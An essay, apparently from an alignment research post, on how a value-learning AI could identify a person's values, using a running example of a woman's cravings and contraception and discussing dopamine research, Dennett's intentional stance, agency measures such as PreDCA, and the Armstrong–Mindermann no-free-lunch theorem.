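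This pluralism suits a value learner. It could take Maya's word about her ankle, check the reasons she gives against what motivated her, and revise its concept of wanting if brain research showed that the word covers two different things. Rupert goes further in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science* and gives the personal level no special standing. In his view, a distinction belongs in cognitive science only if the best models of the data use it. A learner that followed Rupert would have no reason to start with Maya's account of what she values.

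### What the reward circuitry promotes

If a brain system can have goals, even in a stretched sense, then a value learner could take Maya's values to be whatever her reward circuitry promotes. This would be a third candidate, besides evolution's purposes and her own goals. The circuitry relies heavily on the chemical dopamine and steers animals toward things such as food and sex. This candidate is attractive because researchers might be able to measure something like a reward function in the brain, whereas inverse reinforcement learning has to infer one from behaviour.

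De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates the standard model with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. The mouse's brain keeps an estimate, V, of the future reward to expect from each situation. When the situation changes from s to s′, the estimate for s changes by

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward that has just arrived. Suppose the cheese counts as 1 and the mouse expected nothing. Then δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the estimate for the sound rises from 0 to 1. The next time the sound comes before cheese, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the mouse got what it expected. Research since the 1990s suggests that the activity of dopamine neurons encodes δ.

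Maya's brain rewards sugar whether or not she has children, so what this circuitry promotes differs from the spread of genes. It can also differ from what Maya is trying to do, as it seems to on Fridays.

### "Wanting" without "liking"

A learner that tried to infer values from the reward circuitry would need a way to identify the right signal. Dopamine once seemed the obvious choice because the dominant theory was that it produced pleasure.

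Kent Berridge and colleagues tested this with mutant mice, in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003). The mutants had 10 per cent of the normal amount of a protein that clears dopamine from the gaps between neurons, so they had 70 per cent more dopamine there than ordinary mice. Both groups learned to run down a runway for a sweet reward. The mutants needed fewer trials to learn, left the start box sooner, paused less often and were harder to distract.

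The researchers also gave the mice sugar and watched their faces. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rodents react similarly. The mutants went after sugar more eagerly than the ordinary mice did, but they showed no more signs of pleasure when they tasted it.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes earlier experiments that removed dopamine instead of adding it. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two brain regions never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when researchers infused a sweet solution into their mouths, their faces showed the normal signs of pleasure. Parkinson's patients, who have also lost dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about rewards. Robinson and Berridge call the motivation that depends on dopamine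 "wanting" and the reaction to the taste "liking". They put "wanting" in quotation marks because it needn't be a conscious desire.

A learner that measured value by dopamine would conclude that the mutant mice valued sugar more than ordinary mice did, and that the depleted rats valued hardly anything. If it measured value by facial reactions, it would conclude that they all valued sugar about equally. Even if the learner measured both signals exactly, it still might not know which of them, if either, was the animal's value.

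The two signals may not be fully independent. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reviews experiments in which animals licked a sweet solution in shorter bursts after a drug blocked some of their dopamine receptors. Diluting the sugar has the same effect, so the drug may have reduced their pleasure. But even if dopamine contributes to pleasure, the mutant mice ran harder without showing more pleasure, so a learner would still have to determine which signal mattered.

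"Wanting" can also differ from what people report. Robinson and Berridge describe a study in which cocaine users chose between two buttons, one for saline and one for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Hornsby's view fits this case well, because the users had no reason of their own to prefer that button, and a subpersonal cause explains why they pressed it. A learner that relied on the presses alone would supply more of something the users considered worthless.

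### Sotala's definition

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) takes account of Berridge's research and tries to define values in terms of the brain without reducing them to one signal. Sotala thinks choices are a poor guide to values too. In a task called Less Is More, children point at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receive the treats on the tray they didn't point at. Three-year-olds frequently point at the five, although they understand the rule. A value learner that treated the pointing as a rational choice would infer that they wanted fewer treats.

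On Sotala's definition, human values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function, V in the mouse example. The brain groups together situations that have led to reward, and the resulting concept takes on a pleasant feeling. The person then values what the concept represents for its own sake. Suppose Maya looked after her grandmother as a teenager and felt close to her. The idea of looking after people in general might have come to feel good, and might still feel good after her grandmother's death.

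This definition draws on both levels, since the value function belongs to a theory of how brains learn but the feeling is Maya's. When "wanting" and "liking" conflict, Sotala favours "liking", because "wanting" something without "liking" it seems closer to an undesired compulsion than to what is truly important to us. Sotala calls this a preliminary conjecture. It is plausible, but it comes from thinking about what matters to people and could not have come from measuring brains.

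Hornsby would presumably object that the value function only enables Maya to value nursing. On this view, valuing nursing involves seeing reasons for it, such as that patients need care. If Maya became convinced that nurses did more harm than good, she would have a reason to give up her plan, even if the idea still felt warm. Sotala could reply that the new belief would change the feeling. If it did, a learner would have to understand her reasons to predict that change. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, also thinks that identifying values with the brain's representations of expected value or reward is incomplete.

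A preference for "liking" doesn't settle what to do about the sweets either. Maya likes them, and she may not like studying pharmacology. Sotala acknowledges that the framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, such as an addict's desire not to desire a drug. But Sotala offers a useful safeguard by judging the learner's own actions by the person's values. The learner couldn't rewire Maya's brain to make her love pharmacology if she would object to that. To apply this rule, the learner has to find out what Maya thinks of the rewiring, which is a question about her at the personal level.

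### Reward as evidence

David Lorell and John Wentworth (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, propose that reward signals are evidence about a person's values, and that people learn what they value from this evidence much as they learn about anything else. For example, somebody might believe they value power, then feel unexpectedly squeamish about stepping on others to get it. They have learned something about their values, which may have been the same all along.

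Lorell and Wentworth think a person's values are real to the extent that a single consistent valuation would compactly explain many of her reward signals. They compare this to a television that shows an unfamiliar object from different sides. Viewers can learn about the object even though it exists only on the screen. They can also tell when the picture is unreliable. If half the screen turns blue, they conclude that the television is faulty, not that half the object has become a blue square. Likewise, someone who feels a drug rush can conclude that the drug is interfering with her reward signals and hasn't changed her values.

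De Font-Reaulx defends a similar view and compares reward to signals from the retina, which help us judge distance but aren't themselves distances. Evidence from other sources can correct a misleading signal, as when somebody who wants a donut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. De Font-Reaulx also points out that learning from the signal alone would fail if healthy eating matters to a person but the signal tracks sugar. Their estimates wouldn't settle on the right values, however long they kept learning this way. Maya's case could be like this. Eating more sweets wouldn't teach her what was wrong with them, but a conversation with her dentist might.

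The signals in these proposals are subpersonal, while learning about one's values seems to be something a person does. A defender of the autonomy view would object to joining the two. Maya can't observe her dopamine. Her evidence is that sweets taste good, or that some idea makes her uneasy, and these are already facts about the whole person. A signal she knows nothing about might cause her to change her mind, but it couldn't be her reason for doing so. Most of the proposal would still hold if feelings replaced signals. Her values would then be something she learns about from her experience, rather than just a pattern in her brain's signals.

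A commenter on the post raises a harder problem. Some drug users say that the drug is awesome and that they value it, while others say that it is hacking their reward system. The commenter thinks the two groups differ in whether the thought of themselves pursuing the drug seems good or bad to them. If so, people call a motive an intrusion because they already reject it, and the label doesn't explain why they should reject it. Lorell and Wentworth could reply that we know how drugs interfere with reward whether or not we approve of them, just as we know how televisions break. This reply seems fair for cocaine, but it is less help with sweets, which please Maya through the same sense of taste as any other food.

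### The packet on Friday

Suppose Maya made her decision on Monday because the dentist had found two cavities. On Friday she passes the shop, sees a packet of sweets, craves them and buys them.

Both of Maya's motives can be described at the personal level and at the subpersonal level. At the personal level, she has decided to eat fewer sweets to protect her teeth, but she also wants these sweets because they taste good. At the subpersonal level, the packet has come before sugar many times, so her dopamine neurons respond to it, perhaps more strongly than to the sugar itself. Other systems in her brain store Monday's plan and bring it back to mind. Since both motives have causes in her brain, a learner can't favour the decision on the ground that only the craving does.

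Drayson's encyclopedia entry discusses several tests for whether a mental state belongs to the person. Awareness and influence on behaviour don't separate Maya's two motives, since she is aware of both and the craving influences her behaviour at least as much as the other motive does. A stricter test requires the person to endorse the state. Drayson applies it to people who sincerely reject racism but whose quick responses fit racial stereotypes. Their bias counts as theirs if it only has to guide their behaviour, but not if they have to endorse it. By the stricter test, a craving that Maya rejects isn't fully hers.

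On Friday, though, she may not reject the craving. The commenter on Lorell and Wentworth's post describes someone made tired by an allergy pill. At first they see the tiredness as something the pill is doing to them, but as it grows they may give up their plans and just want to sleep. In the shop, Maya may decide that she has had a hard week and deserves some sweets. She would then endorse the craving as sincerely as she endorsed Monday's decision.

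A better reason to give the decision more weight is that Maya took more into account when she made it. On Monday she knew about her teeth and knew she would miss the sweets. Her craving responds to the packet and to how sweets taste, but not to the state of her teeth. If the dentist called and said the X-rays belonged to another patient, she would drop the decision, but learning that the cavities were real probably wouldn't stop the craving.

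The learner should also find out how much she enjoys the sweets. If she hurries through the packet and hardly notices the taste, the craving was a poor guide even to her pleasure. If she loves every one, the decision takes away something she values, and the learner should account for that loss.

Some decisions deserve less weight than the cravings they oppose. Suppose Maya had no cavities and gave up sweets on Monday because a colleague had mocked her weight. By Friday she has calmed down, thinks the remark was stupid and wants her sweets. The learner should favor what she wants on Friday, because she is now judging more clearly. It could also ask her on a Sunday, when she is neither hungry nor upset, and remind her how the last few Fridays went. She might ask for a route home that avoids the shop, or settle on one packet a week.

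Evidence about Maya's brain could change her answer. Robinson and Berridge discuss Parkinson's patients who develop an addiction-like syndrome while taking medication for the disease. If Maya's cravings had begun when she started a medicine that acts on dopamine, she would want to know about the possible link, and she might well trust the cravings less. The learner could tell her about it and ask again.

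All this is possible only if the learner can talk to Maya. If it had only her shopping records, it might predict her purchases just as well by assuming that she contains two agents, a careful one in charge on Mondays and a greedy one in charge on Fridays.

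## Can prediction and simplicity tell a learner which system is the agent?

If the learner can't ask Maya, it could try each of these descriptions and keep the one that predicts her best. In Dennett's chess example, the human player treats the computer as an agent only because doing so helps predict its moves. But a very capable learner might predict Maya accurately without treating anything as an agent.

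*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) discusses an objection of this kind from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose some Martians are such good physicists that they can predict what people will do from the movements of particles. They know days in advance where the Dow Jones average will close, though they see only particles and no brokers or bids. They would not need to mention beliefs or desires to predict people, just as clever engineers don't need to mention them to predict a thermostat. If so, perhaps people have beliefs and desires only from the point of view of observers who are worse at physics.

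Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords vibrate. But he could have moved his fingers differently, or somebody else could have placed the order, and the market would have reacted the same way. A description in terms of particles leaves out what these events have in common, which is that somebody ordered 500 shares.

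In another version, a Martian competes with a human at prediction. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. The caller is coming home early with the boss, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among many other things, that the car will slow at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to anyone who couldn't take the intentional stance.

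The Martian predicts as accurately as the human, though with far more work, so accuracy alone would give a learner as capable as the Martian no reason to take the intentional stance. No real machine will predict Maya's behavior from her particles, but one with records from millions of shoppers might predict that she will buy sweets on Friday without representing her as wanting anything. It would still have no basis for deciding whether to help her buy them. A value learner's job is to find out what somebody wants, so it needs the intentional stance even if it could predict that person's behavior without it.

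People can take the intentional stance toward a system even when they know the physics behind it. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) describes an experiment at Argonne National Laboratory in which physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water in an alternating magnetic field, and the spheres lined up into snakes. When a snake picked up a plastic bead, the bead became its head. The snake then swam about collecting loose spheres, and it went faster as it grew. Standard physics explains all of this, but a journalist who saw the videos wrote that the snake "acts hungry", and one of the physicists joked about its bad temper. A learner that helped whatever it found convenient to describe as an agent might therefore help the snake collect nickel.

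Dennett requires that the intentional stance let us predict something we couldn't otherwise have predicted. This rules out some silly cases, such as saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. That correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew this and made up the belief and desire to fit. He says that people can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

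### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to make this more exact. Sending a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if each dot is sent separately. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. On this account, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the full list of dots, whether or not anyone has found that description. The prediction "She'll duck if you throw a brick at her" easily meets this standard, since the alternative is to trace light from the brick to her eyes and signals from her eyes to her muscles.

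Two different patterns in the same data can both be useful for prediction. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern that is often wrong, while Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong less often. Both make money. Brown says his pattern is the real one and Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones points out how long Brown takes to work out each bet. Dennett thinks they may both be right.

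Dennett extends this to people. Brown and Jones now have rival accounts of what Ella believes and wants, and over the years they predict her behavior about equally well. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Jones can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account is correct, and that the choice between them would be pragmatic.

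The philosopher Donald Davidson was less troubled by rival interpretations. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett rejects the comparison because Brown and Jones sometimes make different predictions. The comparison fits a value learner even less well, because two accounts of Maya could predict the same purchases and still differ on what would help her.

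Both readings of Maya might count as real patterns by this standard. From the short statement that she behaves like an animal that seeks to spread its genes, someone who knew nothing else about her could predict that she eats, sleeps, avoids cliffs and is kinder to her sister's children than to strangers. But the statement is wrong about the pill. An account of Maya's own goals takes longer to state and makes fewer mistakes. The learner has to decide how much extra length the extra accuracy is worth, and several researchers have proposed formal ways to do this.

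### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) propose a test that compares two kinds of description. A device is a rule that assigns a probability to each output, based on the inputs and outputs so far. An agent chooses its outputs to do well by some function, such as one that rewards reaching a place. One can describe any system either way, but one description may be much shorter. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe as following a rule (heat when the room is cold) or as having an aim (keep the room near the set temperature). The network inside AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the program is easy to describe as wanting to win.

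The test uses Bayes' rule. Write D for the average probability that the devices under consideration would have produced the observed behaviour, and A for the same average over agents with different goals. Both averages give some devices and goals more weight than others, typically the simpler ones. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, then

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

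To calculate A, the observer works out the best actions for each goal and assumes that the agent usually takes one of them, but takes some other action with probability ε. Orseau and colleagues average over all values of ε, so nobody has to specify the agent's error rate in advance.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move could depend only on the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different fixed rules. An agent could have one of four goals, one for each balloon. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of D and of A, so a lower number means a better description.

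| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Each difference of one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The odds that the triangle was an agent were about 940 to 1 when it went straight to a balloon. They were nearly 100,000 to 1 when it took the long way round, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would hardly ever have got there. An agent can therefore be quite inefficient, as Maya is, and still pass the test. The random walk was judged 92 per cent likely to be a device, though neither description fitted it well.

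The triangle that switched goals resembles Maya on Mondays and Fridays. Its score of 30.3 comes from a version of the test that lets the agent switch goals occasionally. When Orseau and colleagues assumed a single fixed goal, the agent description scored 92.1, and the device description scored better. So a learner that assumed one fixed goal might conclude that Maya isn't an agent. If it allowed her goals to change, it would find a single agent who sometimes wants sweets and sometimes healthy teeth. The test still wouldn't rule out two agents sharing her body.

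A bigger problem with using the test to find the agent is that it applies only to a system someone has already picked out. The triangle moved as it did because an experimenter steered it, presumably straight to the balloon to give an example of rational behaviour for a paper. The test result was correct in that the path looks like the path of something that wants a balloon, but the test didn't cover the experimenter. Orseau and colleagues say that they assume "a clearly identified system", and they leave out the design stance altogether. Someone who thinks that Maya carries out her genes' purposes, as the triangle carried out the experimenter's, wouldn't change their mind because she passes the test.

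The result also depends on how the observer sets up the averages. In the most general version, every computer program counts as a possible device, and longer programs get less weight. Adding a program that works out the best actions turns any agent description into a device description, so the device description is never much longer. If devices also lose weight for taking a long time to run, they are penalized for planning while agents are not, and Orseau and colleagues warn that then "everything may look like an agent". To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for complicated goals. This seems reasonable, but an observer who applied a different penalty would classify some systems differently. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

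### Goals for everything

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that, without some further restriction, a learner can't tell agents from other systems by looking for those that behave as if they had goals.

They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist makes up an environment that the system might believe it is in and marks certain events in it as successes. If no other behavior would make at least one success more likely in that environment, the theorist may treat the system as having those beliefs and that goal. The imagined environment needn't resemble the real one, because people can be wrong about where they are.

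Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. If the system's behaviour involves no randomness, at least one interpretation makes that behaviour the single best option. To construct this interpretation, the theorist assumes that the system will succeed if it does exactly what it does, and that any departure makes success impossible. McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to attempts to detect agents from their behaviour, such as the agents-and-devices test.

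This means that logic alone can't refute the fitness reading. Suppose for simplicity that nothing Maya does is random. One can then say that she wants as many descendants as possible and believes that any woman who misses a pill, skips a nursing class or walks past the sweet shop on a Friday will never have any. Given these beliefs, she is behaving perfectly. Nobody would accept this account, because it is absurdly complicated. We reject such an account when it needs a new story for every fact. Dennett describes a similar defence of the view that someone who shot herself had wanted to live. She thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, because of some fantasy, which she had because of something else, and so on.

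McGregor and colleagues' framework lists the interpretations that fit but has no rule for ranking them. They call such a rule a crucial missing component, and they suspect that the answer has to do with the limited memory and computing power of real agents.

Their work also gives a reason for caution when inferring beliefs from behaviour. Suppose Maya posts an application to a nursing school and is 90 per cent sure that it arrived. The next day she posts a second copy. This copy matters only if the first was lost, so she acts as she would if she were certain that it had been. In general, an agent that wants to succeed at least once should act as though it hasn't succeeded yet, because its actions make a difference only in that case. A learner that took Maya's behaviour as a direct guide to her beliefs would wrongly conclude that she was sure the first copy had been lost.

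### Kosoy's measure

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a score that does rank interpretations. *PreDCA*, an overview of Kosoy's plan for a safe AI system, gives the formulas. Take a system G and a utility function U, which assigns a number to how well things turn out. Now replace G's way of behaving with one chosen at random, and ask how likely it is that the replacement would do at least as well by U. The score is

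g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as G does).

If only one random policy in 1,024 does as well, g is 10 bits. If half of them do, g is 1 bit, and it would be odd to say that G was trying to achieve U.

A high score isn't enough, because one can make up a utility function for anything. A table is extremely good at being exactly the table it is, and almost any other arrangement would do worse. So the measure subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. Being this exact table takes a very long program. A system counts as agent-like to the extent that g(G | U) − K(U) is large for some U. The same difference gives the odds between two utility functions, since the probability that G has utility function U is proportional to

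2^(g(G | U) − K(U)).

Each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis doubles the odds against it. This penalty would be enough to reject the hypothesis that Maya believes missing a pill will leave her childless forever, at least if the learner also penalized complicated beliefs. Describing an environment in which every departure from her behavior leaves her worse off would take about as many bits as describing the behavior itself.

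An invented example shows what happens with more sensible candidates. Suppose Maya's own goals take 40 bits to describe and score 60, which means that only one random policy in about 10¹⁸ would serve them as well as she does. Fitness takes only 10 bits to describe. In a modern city, where she takes the pill and spends her money on a nursing course, her behaviour serves it rather badly and scores 15. The results are

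own goals: 60 − 40 = 20
fitness: 15 − 10 = 5.

Her own goals are ahead by 15 bits, or odds of about 33,000 to 1.

Now put a woman with the same desires, as far as that is possible, among her ancestors. She likes sweet food, enjoys sex, and wants to look after people. No contraceptives or wages separate what she wants from having descendants. Suppose her own goals score the same as before but her behaviour now scores 50 for fitness. Then

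own goals: 60 − 40 = 20
fitness: 50 − 10 = 40.

The fitness reading is ahead by 20 bits, or about a million to one, though the woman wants the same things as she did in the city. Her own goals still fit her behaviour better, by 60 to 50, but the fitness reading is so much shorter that it scores higher overall. The learner would be very confident and wrong. Its mistake might not show at first, since food and safety serve both her goals and her fitness, but it would show when the learner could offer her something new, such as a way to have sex without getting pregnant. She might be delighted to have it, but the learner would calculate that it should keep it from her.

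A learner could avoid this mistake by asking how she would behave in more than one setting. If it draws the random policies separately for each setting, the share that do as well in both is the product of the two shares, so the scores add. But it has to describe the goal only once:

own goals: 60 + 60 − 40 = 80
fitness: 15 + 50 − 10 = 55.

The reading based on Maya's own goals scores better again, by 25 bits. A longer description makes up for its extra length if it keeps predicting well in new situations. The measure could therefore be quite good at telling the two readings apart, provided the learner has evidence from situations where they predict different behavior, or knows enough about Maya to work out what she would do in those situations.

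These results also depend on the language in which the learner writes its programs. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe fitness. The description would be short in a language with a short word for "gene" and long in one that mentioned only particles, though the description of nursing would presumably be long in that language too. If fitness took 35 bits instead of 10, it would score only 15 in the ancestral setting and lose. With enough evidence, the choice of language stops mattering, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of bits to a description, but the learner might have to act before then.

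### Could natural selection be the user?

Kosoy's *PreDCA* (precursor detection, classification and assistance) is meant to let an AI find the user it should help when it doesn't already know who that is.

The proposal relies on a theory for reasoning about computations as well as physical things, which *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, develops. One part of the theory, the bridge transform, determines roughly which computations the universe is running. The AI checks whether the world would look different if a certain program had given a different answer. Suppose a program tests whether numbers are prime. If its calling some prime composite would have changed what appeared on somebody's screen, then the world is running that program. A person also counts as a program, with what they see and hear as input and what they do as output.

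The AI then looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing by behaving differently. Its programmer is one example. Infinitely many programs would produce the behaviour the AI knows about, and it selects the one with the highest g − K, together with that program's utility function. Next it removes unlikely users. The user should be causally close to the AI, so a person at the keyboard ranks ahead of a person in the next room. The user's g should also lie in the range expected of a human, which is meant to exclude hypothetical superintelligences that might get the AI to serve them instead. Finally, the AI combines the utility functions of the remaining candidates and acts on the result. It uses what each person wanted before it started running, so it can't make its job easier by changing what they want.

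*PreDCA* doesn't consider whether natural selection is a precursor, so any answer is an inference. Selection passes the first test in a way, because if different animals had survived, there would have been no programmers and no AI. But only an agent can be a precursor, and an agent has inputs, outputs and a boundary. Selection has no obvious boundary, since it consists of organisms living and dying all over the planet. One could still impose a boundary by treating the variants in a population as inputs and the survivors as outputs. With "produce organisms that reproduce well" as its utility function, selection would do far better than a process that picked survivors at random. Its g could be very large and its utility function fairly simple. On these assumptions selection would count as an agent, possibly a much better one than Maya, even though, as von Bülow argued, talk of its beliefs and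 desires adds nothing to the facts.

The later steps would probably rule out natural selection, because it acted on the programmer's ancestors long before anyone used the keyboard and its g might well be outside the human range. But then the AI would ignore natural selection because Kosoy told it to look for a nearby human, and the measure of agency wouldn't have helped.

Ruling out natural selection as the agent also blocks only one way the AI could arrive at evolution's purposes. The AI might correctly identify Maya at the keyboard as the agent and then conclude that her utility function is fitness, as the learner in the ancestral setting did. Requiring the agent to be close to the AI and of roughly human ability doesn't prevent this, because Maya meets both requirements. Only the comparison of utility functions can prevent it, and that comparison depends on the settings and the language.

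### Choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues would expect these difficulties. In their account, an observer has to choose a reference frame before saying whether a system is an agent, and the boundary around the system is only one part of that frame. The other parts are a way of telling whether the system is the source of its actions, a rule for which goals count as meaningful, and a rule for which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

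The source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. If a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we would normally say that the ball or its operator did it, though one could describe the wall as taking the action of falling. One model of Maya taking her pill might contain her plans, her conversation with the doctor and the packet in her bathroom. In that model, Maya is clearly the source of what happens. A population geneticist's model might contain only gene frequencies, births and deaths, so it would include the effect of her decision on the number of births but not Maya as the person who made it.

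Without a rule for assigning goals, an observer could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues mention simplicity as one possible rule and Dennett's criterion of usefulness as another. Adaptation is just as hard to define. For example, Maya buys sweets when she is tired and fruit when she isn't. One observer may say that she adapts to her mood, and another that she has followed one fixed rule for years.

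Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. They acknowledge that some principles for choosing a frame might be defensible, and suggest studying predictive power as one. But predictive power alone is a strange principle for a value learner to rely on. A frame containing only gene frequencies might predict the next thousand years of human evolution better than one containing Maya's plans, but it would be the wrong frame for finding out whether she wants a child.

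Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reach a similar conclusion about goals in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They examine a measure on which something has a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimising for that goal. In their running example, a mouse that keeps moving toward the cheese in a maze gets a high score for wanting cheese. But the mouse may want this piece, or any piece, or to stave off hunger, and it would move the same way in each case. We can always add another detail to the description of a goal, and they see no general method for deciding where to stop.

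The problem applies to Maya as well. She might want this packet, sweets in general, or a treat after a hard week. A learner can tell some of these goals apart by changing the situation, as the shop did when it began to stock sugar-free sweets. It can't tell all of them apart, but it can leave the question open if two descriptions of her goal would never lead it to act differently. It can't leave open whether she wants sweets or descendants, because it would let her keep the pill in the first case and take it away in the second.

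Looking inside the system may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that systems can pursue the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no recognisable trace inside them. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim, because the networks were very simple and the program saw only their raw numbers. Berridge's research on "wanting" and "liking" is better evidence that looking inside may not reveal a single goal.

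Rajcic and Søgaard say that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively", and that a measurement shows how a system relates to the model used to study it. They think researchers can still use such measures but should state the assumptions behind them. This is close to Dennett's view that we are free to choose the stance, but its success is objective. Once somebody has chosen Maya as the system, listed the candidate goals, and decided which situations count and how to penalize complexity, it is a matter of fact that fitness explains her life in the city worse than her own goals do. Two learners with the same settings and evidence would have to agree on this.

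A learner's builders have to supply those settings, and the choice of Maya as the agent matters most. Had they chosen the population geneticist's frame, every calculation could be correct without being about what Maya wants. Even choosing Maya doesn't determine her goal, because an inefficient path to one goal can look like an efficient path to another, and simplicity doesn't always tell them apart. The triangle that took 66 steps to reach its balloon may have been bad at finding balloons, or the long route may have been part of its goal.

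## Once a person is taken as the agent, does her behaviour reveal her values?

Maya's purchases raise the same doubt as the triangle's detour. If she buys sweets on a Friday after deciding on Monday not to, she may want to protect her teeth and be bad at it, or she may want the sweets and be good at getting them. Watching her for longer wouldn't be enough to tell which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a learner that knew what she would do in every possible situation couldn't tell from that alone.

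### Planners and rewards

They treat a person's behaviour as the product of two things. A reward function R gives the person's goals. A planner p turns goals into actions, and it includes all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. For each reward function, the planner returns a policy π. A planner–reward pair fits the person if

p(R) = π.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers R by assuming that p is perfect or makes only random mistakes. But people make systematic mistakes, such as forgetting things, planning too few steps ahead and giving too much weight to the present. A learner therefore has to infer both p and R from behaviour, which isn't enough to determine both.

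The theorem is a "no free lunch" result, the usual name for a proof that no method can succeed without assumptions. It states that every reward function fits every policy. For any reward function R, a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives satisfies p(R) = π, so Maya's behaviour can't rule out any R. However the learner acts, there is also some reward function for which its regret (the reward it could have obtained minus the reward it did obtain) is at least half of the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the theorem to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further premises.

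Asking Maya doesn't get around the theorem, because her answer is also part of her behaviour. If she says she doesn't want a baby, some possible planner would produce that sentence from a desire for one. We normally assume that people mostly tell the truth about what they want. This is a good assumption, but it is about her planner, and the learner needs it before it can learn anything from her answers.

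### Four readings of one choice

One morning Maya can take her pill or skip it, and she takes it. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs, which they call degenerate, that would fit this choice and everything else she does. The table also includes a mistaken fitness seeker, an illustration that isn't from their paper.

| Pair | Reward for taking the pill | Reward for skipping it | How the planner chooses |
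|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner, reward fitted to behaviour | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Indifferent planner, no reward | 0 | 0 | Takes the pill whatever the rewards are |
| Reversed planner, reversed reward | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Mistaken fitness seeker (illustration) | 0 | 1 | Usually picks the highest reward, but picks the lowest when contraception is involved |

All four predict that Maya takes the pill, but a learner should treat her very differently depending on which one it accepts. With the perfect planner, whatever she does scores 1 and everything else scores 0. If she forgets her pill one Sunday, forgetting was what she wanted, and the learner shouldn't remind her. With the indifferent planner, nothing is better or worse for her, so the learner has no reason to help her or to leave her alone. With the reversed planner, everything she does is the worst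 thing she could have done, and the learner should try to stop all of it.

The mistaken fitness seeker wants as many descendants as possible. She pursues this goal competently when she eats, keeps away from cliffs and looks after her nieces, but she consistently makes mistakes about contraceptive pills and family size. A learner that accepted this reading would take away her pills and believe it was helping her get what she wanted. It would treat her as an agent with goals, as the intentional stance requires, but would still serve evolution's purposes.

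This reading, which attributes a bias to Maya, is harder to refute than the reading that she wants descendants but has false beliefs about how to get them. We could test the false-belief reading by correcting her beliefs, but a bias may survive correction. Some people, for example, know that they always underestimate how long a job will take and still underestimate the next one.

Several research groups have come close to this reading, without intending to, by suggesting that apparent biases may be efficient uses of limited brainpower in the environments where people evolved. If so, a learner could use knowledge of those environments to infer what people's planners are like. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly evolution's goals, "which is certainly not the case". Their second point seems right to me,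 because a habit can be efficient only relative to a goal. Someone who calls Maya's sweet tooth an efficient way to collect energy has already assumed that energy was the goal.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

The mistaken fitness seeker and the degenerate pairs both look contrived. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, favours the degenerate pairs rather than ruling them out. Like Kosoy, they measure complexity by program length.

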